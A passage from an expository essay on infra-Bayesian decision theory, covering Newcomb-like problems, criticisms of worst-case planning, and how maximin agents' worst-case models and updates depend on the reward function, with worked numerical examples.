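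Plotted against x, this value is a line that becomes less steep at x = 2/3, which makes it a concave function. The same is true for rewards over many outcomes:

L(αf + (1 − α)g) ≥ αL(f) + (1 − α)L(g), for every α between 0 and 1.

This is because the pair that gives the mixture αf + (1 − α)g its lowest value assigns at least L(f) to f and at least L(g) to g. The value it assigns to the mixture is the weighted average of the values it assigns to f and g. L is also monotone, so raising the reward for an outcome never lowers the value of L.

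Legendre-Fenchel duality gives the converse. Subject to some technical conditions, every monotone concave rule for valuing rewards is the minimum over some set of pairs (m, b). One can therefore define an infradistribution by the values it assigns, without mentioning any models. Kosoy said on AXRP that she finds this description more elegant. A probability distribution gives expected values that are linear in the reward, whereas infra-Bayesianism requires only that the values be monotone and concave. She compared concavity to risk aversion. One can't tell from the rule alone how much of the concavity comes from missing information and how much from caution. Hill had the same difficulty with Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors.

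### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, Omega, a predictor that is never wrong, offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and always holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Agents that take only box B therefore leave with $1 million, while agents that take both leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, still recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in them.

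The contents of box B depend on the agent's policy, but an environment, as defined so far, responds only to actions the agent has taken. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe a hypothesis more generally as a function that assigns to each policy a set of distributions over histories. For an ordinary set of environments, these are the distributions that result from following the policy in each one. This description also removes a redundancy. Suppose one environment always returns 0 and another always returns 1. Adding a third that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, makes no difference to an agent with a deterministic policy, because one of the first two would always have given the same result.

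To express Newcomb's problem with ordinary environments, Kosoy and Appel let nature choose Omega's prediction. They then add a rule that the agent enters Nirvana, a state of infinite reward, if its action contradicts the prediction. In thousands of dollars, the rewards are:

| Policy | Predicted "only B", B full | Predicted "both", B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
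| Take both | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |
| Take only B, with Nirvana | 1,000 | ∞ | 1,000 |
| Take both, with Nirvana | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Without Nirvana, the maximin rule recommends taking both boxes. With Nirvana, a wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent compares $1 million with $1,000 and takes only box B. Nirvana changes the rewards for wrong predictions from 0 and 1,001 to infinity, while the predictions and the contents of the boxes are the same in both halves of the table. Omega is never wrong, so the agent never receives the infinite reward, and nothing it observes conflicts with the model.

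An agent that could choose by tossing a coin would contradict either prediction half the time, and so would expect infinite reward. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies. To randomise, the agent takes an action that requests a random number from the environment, and the hypothesis specifies whether Omega can foresee the number.

Kosoy later replaced Nirvana with an impossible transition, for which the set of next-state distributions is empty. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent chooses as before. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops this idea using losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. It also allows distributions whose total probability is less than 1. Winning $1 million has loss 0 and winning $1,000 has loss 1. If the agent's choice contradicts the prediction, the total probability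 is 0, so the expected loss is 0. This is the lowest possible loss, so a contradiction never makes the worst case worse. The worst-case loss is 0 for taking only box B and 1 for taking both.

This version needs a particular scale for the losses, but not an infinite reward. If one subtracted 1 from every loss, winning $1 million would count as −1 and winning $1,000 as 0. A contradiction would still count as 0, which is now worse than winning $1 million, so both policies would have a worst-case loss of 0. Subtracting a constant from every loss never affects a choice in ordinary decision theory, but here it can violate the requirement that the agent treat an impossible event as at least as good as anything that can happen.

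The device also fails if both boxes are transparent and Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. If nature chooses the prediction that the agent would take both, box B is empty and the agent can never prove Omega wrong. No policy can then guarantee more than $1,000, although an agent that Omega correctly expected to take only a full box B would win $1 million. Kosoy's pseudocausality condition excludes such cases by requiring that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. If box B were occasionally full by accident, a wrong prediction would have some chance of leading to infinite reward, and the device would work again.

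One critic objected that Nirvana just builds the result into the model, since the modeller could cross out the impossible cases by hand. That seems right for a single round with known rules. Kosoy replied that the important case is an agent that has to learn the rules by playing repeatedly. If such an agent includes this model among its hypotheses, it must eventually take only box B to perform nearly as well as the model allows. She acknowledged that ordinary reinforcement learning also succeeds in the repeated version of Newcomb's original problem, so problems where ordinary reinforcement learning fails provide better evidence.

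One of these may be counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* scales the losses so that winning $10,000 is a loss of 0, breaking even is about 0.99 and losing $100 is 1. The worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

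### Is planning for the worst absurd?

An early objection to infra-Bayesianism was that the worst case can be very different from the typical one. In the worst case, a person will have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan their days around that possibility. Another reader worried that an agent uncertain about a meteor would spend all its time saying goodbye.

Kosoy replied that the agent plans for the worst case only within each hypothesis and has a prior over the hypotheses. A hypothesis can set an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Planning for an average case instead would require a single prior, which would commit the agent to the false belief that the whole world is simple enough to compute.

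Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that every even digit in the sequence is 0 and each odd digit is independently 1 with probability 0.7, and weight 1 − w to the hypothesis that leaves the odd digits open. If the agent can bet on an odd digit only once, betting on 1 gains 0.4 on average under the first hypothesis and loses 1 in the worst case under the second. The bet is therefore worth 0.4w − (1 − w), and the agent takes it only if w is above about 0.71. A Bayesian who replaced the open hypothesis with a fair coin would bet for any w above 0.

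With 1,000 odd digits to bet on, the agent can do much better by betting on 1 each time and stopping for good if it is ever 5 behind. This policy loses at most 5, whatever the odd digits are. If each digit really is 1 with probability 0.7, the chance of ever falling 5 behind is at most (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%, so the expected gain is at least 0.986 × 400, or about 394. The policy is therefore better than never betting if 394w > 5(1 − w), which holds for any w above about 0.013. The hypothesis that leaves the odd digits open is also true, and no sequence of odd digits could refute it, but it no longer prevents the agent from using the pattern.

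Kosoy's reply therefore works well when the agent has many chances and can recover from a few losses, but it is weaker for decisions that come up only once or cannot be reversed. For example, a person cannot learn their own risk of a fatal stroke by trial and error. They would need a hypothesis that connects their risk to other people's medical records, and they would have to give it enough prior weight from the start. The worst case also covers anything the agent could have learned but has no hypothesis about, so "cannot learn" has to include whatever the agent's hypotheses leave out.

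### Matolcsi's review

In *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi compared the theory with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. He found almost no desirable properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. He thought the theory was well equipped for Newcomb-like problems and probably an improvement when the true environment is outside the agent's models, though he couldn't tell how large. In his technical companion post, he called the general performance guarantees "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy's 2025 regret bounds partly address this criticism.

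Matolcsi's point about traps, actions with irreversible consequences, is harder to answer. He considered the failure to handle traps AIXI's most serious shortcoming as a model of a realistic agent, and infra-Bayesianism was not designed to deal with them. An agent may never try a harmless action because it might be fatal, or may try a fatal one because its prior is too confident. Matolcsi also doubted that hypotheses about only part of the world would save as much effort as Kosoy hoped, because he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would still need infeasibly detailed hypotheses to perform well. In the digits example, the agent earned nothing from the odd digits until it had a hypothesis about them. Matolcsi advised new researchers to try their own approach to these problems before spending months on Kosoy and Appel's mathematics.

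In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi raises a problem about things the agent can never observe. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which the agent is part of the physical world, the agent must act as if no event had negative value. This conflicts with the intuition that creating people who suffer is bad. Matolcsi argues that, under some reasonable extra assumptions, ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same consequence.

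Suppose, for example, that an agent's reward is −1 if a certain bad event happens anywhere in the universe, and 0 otherwise. Its hypothesis does not constrain what happens in places the agent will never see. In the worst case, the event happens there, so the agent's reward is −1 whether or not it also causes the event, and it has no reason to refrain. If the event were good and worth +1, the worst case would be that it happens nowhere else, and the agent would have a reason to bring it about. More experience would not help, because the agent never observes those places. If the reward function instead penalized each occurrence of the bad event separately, the agent would have a reason not to cause another.

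## Why the worst-case model changes with the reward function

An agent's best policy depends on its reward function. Two agents with the same map walk to different doors if they are rewarded for reaching different doors. A Bayesian uses one probability distribution to value every policy under every reward function. A maximin agent keeps one credal set under every reward function, but it values each policy using the distribution in that set that gives the lowest expected reward, so the distribution it uses also depends on the reward function.

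### One coin, two reward functions

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with some probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. It can bet or take a safe action. Under the reward function r₁, the bet gives a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Under r₂, these rewards are swapped. The safe action gives a reward of 0.4 under both functions.

Under r₁, the bet's expected reward is p, which is lowest at p = 0.2. Under r₂, it is 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 0.8. The bet's lower expectation is 0.2 in both cases, so the agent chooses the safe action in both.

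No single prior would lead a Bayesian to make both choices. Playing safe under r₁ requires p ≤ 0.4, while playing safe under r₂ requires 1 − p ≤ 0.4, which means p ≥ 0.6. An observer who assumed the agent was Bayesian would conclude that it thinks heads is unlikely when heads is rewarded and likely when tails is rewarded. Ellsberg's urn produced the same kind of contradiction between different bets, but here the two actions stay the same and only the reward function changes.

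If the agent receives both rewards, r₁ + r₂, the bet yields 1 however the coin lands and the safe action yields 0.8, so the agent bets. The safe action is therefore best under r₁ and under r₂ separately, but not under their sum. This can't happen to a Bayesian agent, because under a single distribution a policy's expected reward for the sum is the sum of its expected rewards. A policy that is best for each reward function is then also best for their sum.

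### Which rewards share a worst case

If an action gives a reward of a on heads and b on tails, its expected reward is b + p(a − b), where p is the probability of heads. This is lowest at p = 0.2 if a is larger than b, and at p = 0.8 if b is larger, so the worst case depends only on which reward is larger. Similarly, in Ellsberg's urn the worst case for any bet that pays more on black than on yellow is an urn without black balls, whatever the bet pays on red.

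*Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022) studies which rewards make each distribution in a credal set the worst case. These rewards form the distribution's normal cone. If the credal set is a polytope, with finitely many corners, the normal cones of the corners cover every possible reward. A small change in the reward therefore often leaves the worst case unchanged, but a change that crosses from one corner's cone into another's also changes which corner is worst.

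The cones also explain when lower expectations add up. Lower expectations are superadditive, meaning that L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). The left side can be larger because the distribution that is worst for f + g need not be worst for f or g alone. Škulj proves that the two sides are equal whenever f and g lie in the same cone, since one distribution is then worst for f, g and f + g. The rewards r₁ and r₂ lie in different cones, and for them the left side is 1 while the right side is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The difference of 0.6 is the width of the interval for p.

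The agent's two valuations are consistent, although no single p would produce both. Since r₁ is worth 0.2, p is never below 0.2, and since r₂ is worth 0.2, p is never above 0.8. Together these bounds recover the whole interval. This is an instance of what *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) calls the Lower Envelope Theorem, a one-to-one correspondence between lower expectations and non-empty closed convex sets of distributions. The lower expectations of all possible rewards therefore determine the credal set completely, while the lower expectation of one reward usually constrains it only slightly.

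### Rescaling, reversing and mixing rewards

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves a maximin choice over a credal set unchanged, by the rules for lower expectations. If the agent acts over many steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step is sure to leave the choice unchanged only when the process lasts equally long under every policy and in every environment. For example, if the process never ends and the discount factor is 0.9, an extra reward of c per step adds 10c to the value of every policy. If the agent could end the process early, a positive c would favour staying in it, as it would for a Bayesian.

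Reversing the sign of a reward moves the worst case to the opposite end of the set. If U(f) is the upper expectation, the largest expected value of f over the set, then L(−f) = −U(f). A maximin agent will pay at most 0.2 for the bet r₁, but will ask at least 0.8 to sell it, which means owing 1 if the coin lands heads. At prices in between it will neither buy nor sell, whereas a Bayesian would buy at any price below p and sell at any price above p.

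Mixing two reward functions changes the value gradually but not linearly. Let the agent's reward be αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂, so the bet pays α on heads and 1 − α on tails. The safe action still pays 0.4.

| α | Worst p for the bet | Lower expectation of the bet | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | Safe |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | Safe |
| 1/2 | Every p | 0.50 | Bet |
| 3/4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Safe |
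| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Safe |

The agent bets when α is between 1/3 and 2/3, because each side of the coin then pays enough to hedge against the other. The bet's value rises and then falls as α increases, because lower expectations are concave. For the same reason, the worst-case value of any fixed policy over a set of environments is concave in the reward function.

This regularity disappears once the agent chooses its best policy for each reward. A Bayesian's best achievable value is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so its value for a mixed reward is never higher than the corresponding weighted average of its values for the two original rewards. The maximin agent's best guarantee is neither convex nor concave in the reward. It is 0.4 at α = 0 and at α = 1 but 0.5 halfway between, so it is not convex. At α = 1/4 it is only 0.4, which is below 0.45, the average of its values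 at α = 0 and α = 1/2, so it is not concave either.

### Worst cases that depend on distant rewards

In a Markov decision process, a reward in one state can change the worst-case transition probabilities in another. In the earlier example, the risky action gave a reward of 1, and the probability p of staying in the good state was between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst case was p = 0.5 because the bad state gave no reward.

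Suppose the bad state instead pays c at every step, which makes it worth 10c. Always taking the risky action is then worth

(1 + 9c(1 − p)) / (1 − 0.9p).

At c = 1 this is 10 for every p. If c is below 1, falling is bad for the agent, so the worst case is p = 0.5. If c is above 1, the agent would rather fall, so the worst case is p = 0.9. Raising c from below 1 to above 1 therefore moves the model that determines the policy's value from one end of the interval to the other, even though the good state's reward and the evidence about its transitions stay the same.

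*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives a formula for this effect when the set is an (s,a)-rectangular ball around a central kernel. For each state and action, the worst-case distribution equals the central one minus a term that depends on the value function, which depends on the reward and the policy. If the reward is also uncertain, the worst-case reward doesn't depend on the policy. The value function also appears in the worst-case kernel for the non-rectangular sets in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where this kernel differs from the central one by the product of two vectors.

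### Least favourable priors

No single prior reproduces the agent's choices under both r₁ and r₂, but game theory explains why a Bayesian could make either choice alone. Suppose nature has to choose a prior over environments at the same time as the agent chooses its policy, instead of seeing the policy and then picking the worst environment. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's best guarantee stays the same if it knows its reward function and there are finitely many environments, states, actions and steps.

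Under these conditions there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a mixture of them. The agent's expected reward is a sum over policies and environments, in which each term is the probability of a policy times the prior weight of an environment times the expected reward for that pair. The standard minimax theorem then gives

max over π of the min over priors = min over priors of the max over π.

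A policy that attains the left side and a prior that attains the right side form a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The maximin policy is therefore also optimal for a Bayesian who holds that prior, which is called a least favourable prior. The expected rewards in the sum depend on the reward function, so changing the reward function changes the game and may change the least favourable prior.

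In the coin example, a Bayesian who believes in a particular p can achieve an expected reward under r₁ equal to the larger of p and 0.4. This is lowest, at 0.4, for every p from 0.2 to 0.4, so all of these values are least favourable. Under r₂, the least favourable values run from 0.6 to 0.8. No p is therefore least favourable under both reward functions, which restates the earlier contradiction.

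A third reward function shows why finding a least favourable prior is not enough to find the maximin policy. Suppose the agent names a side of the coin and receives 1 if it is right. The least favourable value is now p = 0.5, and the agent can guarantee 0.5 by tossing its own fair coin to choose a side. A Bayesian with p = 0.5 is indifferent between randomizing this way and always naming heads, but always naming heads guarantees only 0.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that, in general, a best response to the worst-case prior need not be a maximin policy.

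They also computed worst-case priors for slot machines with unknown winning probabilities. They measured regret against an agent that knows the environment, because otherwise the worst prior could be one under which every reward is zero. For two machines and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was approximately a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution for each machine, which gives slightly more weight to extreme probabilities than a uniform prior does. The worst prior depended heavily on the discount factor and the number of machines. The discount factor describes how the agent values early and late rewards, not how the machines work, so here too the worst prior depends on the agent's goals.

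Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe least favourable distributions in general terms. They work with losses, so lower is better. For any distribution P, let H(P) be the lowest expected loss that someone who knows P can achieve. They call H a generalised entropy because it measures how much uncertainty P leaves for that particular decision. Under broad conditions, the distribution with the highest H in a convex set is least favourable, and some best act against it is also a maximin act.

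For example, suppose one weather model gives sun, cloud and rain the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A forecaster considers both models and every mixture of them. Which distribution is least favourable depends on how a judge scores the forecast:

| Loss | H(P) | Least favourable probabilities of sun, cloud and rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for naming the wrong weather, 0 for the right weather | 1 minus the largest probability | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
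| Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome | 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual weather | Shannon entropy | 0.58, 0.25, 0.17 |

Given the same information, a forecaster's best robust probability of rain is 14% under the Brier score and 17% under the logarithmic score. Choosing the distribution with maximum Shannon entropy gives the robust forecast for the logarithmic score, but other losses require maximizing other entropies.

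A least favourable prior summarises one decision under one reward function, and the agent would need a new one if its goals changed, so it does not represent what the agent believes about the world. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use it, and they warn that the known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also applies to their generalised version of maximum entropy.

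The agent's prior over hypotheses also affects how much the reward function matters. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that p is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and weight 1 − w to the hypothesis that p is exactly 0.7. It values the bet as a Bayesian would with p = 0.7 − 0.5w under r₁ and p = 0.7 + 0.1w under r₂. At w = 0.5 these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.75, and at w = 0.1 they are 0.65 and 0.71. The gap is 0.6w, so it shrinks as the agent moves weight to the precise hypothesis.

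### Why stored values do not add up

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can reuse earlier computation when its reward function changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a simple method for this, which describes each reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as parcels delivered and energy used. For each stored policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of every feature. These totals are called the policy's successor features. When the agent receives a new reward function, it multiplies each total by its new weight and adds up the results. This gives the policy's exact value under the new reward function, with no further learning.

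This works because the agent computes all the totals under the same transition kernel. If it stores worst-case totals instead, each total may come from a different kernel. In the coin example, with r₁ and r₂ as the features, the worst-case total for each feature is 0.2 for the bet and 0.4 for the safe action. For the reward ½r₁ + ½r₂, the weighted sum of these totals is therefore 0.2 for the bet and 0.4 for the safe action. The agent would choose the safe action, although the bet yields 0.5 for certain.

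When all weights are positive, this mistake is on the cautious side, because superadditivity ensures that the weighted sum never exceeds the policy's true worst-case value. With negative weights, which are natural for costs, the sum can exceed it. For the reward ½r₁ − r₂, the stored values give the bet 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the safe action 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the agent would bet. But the bet now yields 0.5 on heads and −1 on tails, so its worst-case expected reward is −0.7, at p = 0.2, whereas the safe action guarantees −0.2.

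The agent can fix this by also storing the highest expected total of each feature and using it wherever the weight is negative. For the bet, this gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.7. In general the result is only a lower bound, and the fix doesn't improve the estimate for the reward ½r₁ + ½r₂, where the stored totals were too pessimistic.

For exact reuse, the agent must store one list of all the feature totals for each model that might be worst. The coin bet needs two lists, (0.2, 0.8) for p = 0.2 and (0.8, 0.2) for p = 0.8. For any new weights, the agent computes both weighted sums and takes the smaller. In a rectangular Markov decision process with 20 states and two extreme distributions in each, a fixed policy could require up to 2²⁰ lists, or just over a million. It will often be more efficient to keep the set of kernels and solve the robust Bellman equation again for each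 new reward, which means planning again without having to relearn the set.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Successor Features* that methods for transfer between rewards typically assume one shared kernel, while robust methods typically assume one fixed reward. Their own method allows both to change by describing kernels and rewards with features and weights. On a grid-based benchmark, it reached 93.6% policy accuracy for combinations of rewards and dynamics not seen in training, against 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. However, the agent must supply the new kernel's weights, and the method computes values for that kernel rather than a minimum over a set of kernels. Nikulski and colleagues avoid worst-case analysis, which they consider overly pessimistic, and their values therefore remain linear in the reward.

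## Updating on observations: where the reward function enters

In the coin and urn examples, the reward function determined which model was worst for a policy but did not change the credal set. To update on an observation, a Bayesian conditions its prior, which doesn't require a reward function. An agent with a credal set can condition every distribution in the set the same way, but it may then prefer a different action from the one in the plan it judged best beforehand. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by making the updated beliefs depend on the reward function.

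### The urn after "not yellow"

In Ellsberg's urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow, so the probability of black, q, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent gets a reward it knew in advance. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black, and gets 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the announcement is "not yellow". Conditioning a distribution on this means dividing its probabilities for red and black by their total, 1/3 + q. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has no yellow ones. The probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent bets on red. This calculation does not use the reward for yellow.

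Before the draw, however, the reward for yellow did matter, because it decides which of Ellsberg's two original choices the agent faces. If yellow pays 0, the choice is between red and black, and the best plan is red because it has the better guarantee. If yellow pays 1, the choice is between "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3, and "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3, so the best plan is black.

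An agent that conditions each distribution separately drops the second plan as soon as it hears the announcement, and it can foresee that it will. This dynamic inconsistency lowers its guarantee, measured before the draw, from 2/3 to 1/3. Letting the agent toss a coin wouldn't help, because after separate conditioning it would bet on each colour with probability 1/2, again regardless of what yellow pays.

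### The infra-Bayesian update

Let A be the event the agent observes, and let g be the reward it would have received if A had not happened. As before, L is the lower expectation over the original set, so L(f on A, g off A) is the guaranteed value of receiving f if A happens and g otherwise. With rewards between 0 and 1, the infra-Bayesian update gives f the new value

[L(f on A, g off A) − L(0 on A, g off A)] / [L(1 on A, g off A) − L(0 on A, g off A)].

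For the urn, A is "not yellow" and g is the reward for yellow:

| Reward if the ball is not yellow | Lower expectation if yellow pays 0 | Lower expectation if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for either colour | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for either colour | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 for red only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 for black only | 0 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 0, the updated value of a bet on red is (1/3 − 0)/(1/3 − 0) = 1, and that of a bet on black is 0. If yellow pays 1, the updated values are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. The agent started with the same credal set and heard the same announcement in both cases. Its updated beliefs differ because the reward for a yellow ball differs, even though the drawn ball isn't yellow.

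If yellow pays 0, the worst urn has no black balls, so a reward for black adds nothing in that urn. A bet on red therefore guarantees as much as a reward for either red or black. The update assigns that reward a value of 1, so the bet on red also has a value of 1. This value does not mean that the agent has become certain the ball is red.

If yellow pays an amount c between 0 and 1, the updated values are 1/(1 + 2c) for red and 2c/(1 + 2c) for black. The agent prefers black when c is above 1/2, which is also when black was the better plan.

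This agreement holds in general, because the update subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides by the same positive number, which preserves their order. Options on A therefore keep the order that the corresponding plans had before the update, provided that g is the reward the agent would actually have received off A.

The update is undefined if the two terms in the denominator are equal. For example, suppose the ball is yellow and the agent would have received 0 for any other colour. The worst urn has no yellow balls, so L is 0 whether the agent receives 0 or 1 on yellow. The update is then undefined, even though yellow may well have had a high probability. A Bayesian update is undefined only for events of probability zero.

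### What the pairs keep track of

The update can also be described using the infradistribution's pairs (m, b), where m gives the outcome weights and b is a constant. A credal set starts with a pair (p, 0) for each distribution p in the set. When the agent observes A, it removes the outcomes outside A from each m, without rescaling the remaining weights, and adds the expected reward from the removed outcomes to the corresponding b. It then subtracts L(0 on A, g off A) from every b and divides every m and b by the denominator of the update formula.

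In the urn, for each q, the initial weights are 1/3 on red, q on black and 2/3 − q on yellow. After the announcement, m keeps the weights on red and black, and b becomes c(2/3 − q). A bet on black has a low chance of winning if the urn has few black balls, but if yellow pays well, such an urn also has a large b, which makes up for the low chance and stops that urn from being the worst case.

The unscaled weights matter because they preserve the probability each model gave to the observation. Suppose the first model gave it a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.01, and under both models the agent expected a reward of 0.6 if it observed anything else. The agent can now choose option A, which is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, or option B, which is worth 0.4 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

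An agent that conditions each model separately compares the minimums, 0.2 and 0.4, and picks the second option, so the model under which the observation was very unlikely determines its choice. If the agent uses pairs instead, an option's value is 0.3 + 0.5 × reward under the likelier model and 0.594 + 0.01 × reward under the other. The first option then has a minimum of 0.596 and the second a minimum of 0.5, so the agent picks the first. The agent needs the constants as well as the unscaled weights. Without the constants, the minimums would be 0.002 and 0.005, and the less likely model would again determine the choice.

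The constants can matter even when the observation doesn't favour either model. In an example that Diffractor and Vanessa give, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two environments, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin landed tails, but if the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

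Saying "tails" after tails is best, since it helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. Always saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side the agent saw is worth 1 and 0.25. The best plan is therefore always to say "tails", which guarantees at least 0.5. Once the coin has landed heads, separate conditioning gives both words a worst case of 0, so they rank equally. The constants, 0.5 and 0.25, preserve the preference for "tails".

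These constants depend on the agent's policy as well as its reward function. If the agent had committed to saying "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25. After heads, saying "heads" would then guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so "heads" would now be the better answer. So to update on an observation, the agent has to know what it would have done after a different one.

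### Why a single distribution needs no reward function

If the set has only one member, L is an ordinary expected value and splits into two parts:

L(f on A, g off A) = P(A) · E(f | A) + the expected reward from outcomes off A.

With a single distribution, the second part is the same in all four terms of the update formula, so it cancels and leaves P(A) · E(f | A) / P(A) = E(f | A), which is ordinary conditioning. With several distributions, the second part generally differs between them and helps determine which is worst, so it can't be cancelled before taking the minimum.

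This argument assumes that the probability of A doesn't depend on what the agent would do after A. That assumption fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time. Reaching town is worth 0.4 to a traveller who pays and 0.5 to one who doesn't, and dying in the desert is worth 0. Once in town, a traveller who conditions on having survived would refuse to pay, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps each policy's probability of reaching town as a weight, so paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The update then rescales both values, which doesn't change their order. The traveller therefore pays, as the best plan required, even though each policy has only one distribution.

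### Changing the reward function after an update

An agent can apply the infra-Bayesian update to its observations one at a time. As long as g stays the same, updating on one event and then on another gives the same result as a single update on both. For each update, the agent must calculate the expected reward on branches that have not occurred, which may be as hard as making the original plan.

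The update also discards information that the agent would need if its reward function changed. A constant of 0.2 might come from a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, or from a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.4. If a new reward function gave a reward of 1 in both cases, the constant should stay at 0.2 in the first case and rise to 0.4 in the second. The agent can't tell from the constant alone which value is right, so it has to go back to the original credal set and repeat its updates with the new rewards. A Bayesian agent can use its updated distribution with any new reward function.

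The updated beliefs may also no longer form a credal set. If yellow pays 1/2, a bet on black has an updated value of 1/2, and so does a bet that pays only 1/2 on black. Raising the payment above 1/2 doesn't increase the value, because an urn without black balls then becomes the worst case. With a credal set, halving a bet's payments would always halve its lower expectation.

### The reward function and the weights on hypotheses

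An infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over hypotheses, which it must update. Where Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, Kosoy and Appel's generalisation multiplies it by the denominator of the update formula, calculated for that hypothesis:

L(1 on A, g off A) − L(0 on A, g off A).

This is how much the agent's guarantee under that hypothesis depends on what it receives if A happens. It equals P(A) when the hypothesis contains a single distribution, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule in that case. When the hypothesis contains several distributions, it depends on the reward function.

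Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the 60 balls are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that there are 30 of each. Under the precise hypothesis, "not yellow" has probability 2/3. Under the open hypothesis, the multiplier is 1/3 if yellow pays 0 and 1 if yellow pays 1. After the announcement, the weight on the open hypothesis is therefore

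(1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3 if yellow pays 0, and 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 if yellow pays 1.

The same announcement lowers the weight of the open hypothesis under one reward function and raises it under the other. If yellow pays 0, combining the updated values from both hypotheses gives 2/3 for red and 1/3 for black. If yellow pays 1, it gives 2/5 for red and 3/5 for black. The agent therefore still follows its best plan in both cases.

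The difference is largest for the hypothesis of total ignorance. If the agent would have received 0 whenever A didn't happen, the multiplier is 0 and the hypothesis drops out. If it would have received 1, the multiplier is 1, and no other hypothesis has a higher one. The updated weights therefore can't be read as degrees of confidence in the hypotheses the way a Bayesian's posterior probabilities can.

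### Earlier update rules

In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered a rule equivalent to Kosoy and Appel's update, expressed through preferences. Under that rule, the agent prefers f to f′ after observing A exactly when it previously preferred "f on A, g off A" to "f′ on A, g off A". Kosoy counted the description in terms of pairs and concave functions, and the connections to reinforcement learning and Newcomb's problem, as contributions.

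The work she referred to is *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993), which also studies maximum likelihood rules. Such a rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions those on it. After "not yellow", only the urn without yellow balls is left, so the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 2/3. These are the infra-Bayesian values for the case where yellow pays 1. The match reflects Gilboa and Schmeidler's result that maximum likelihood rules coincide with rules for non-additive probabilities for decision makers whom both theories can describe. When probabilities are non-additive, the weight of "black or yellow" can exceed the sum of the weights of black and yellow.

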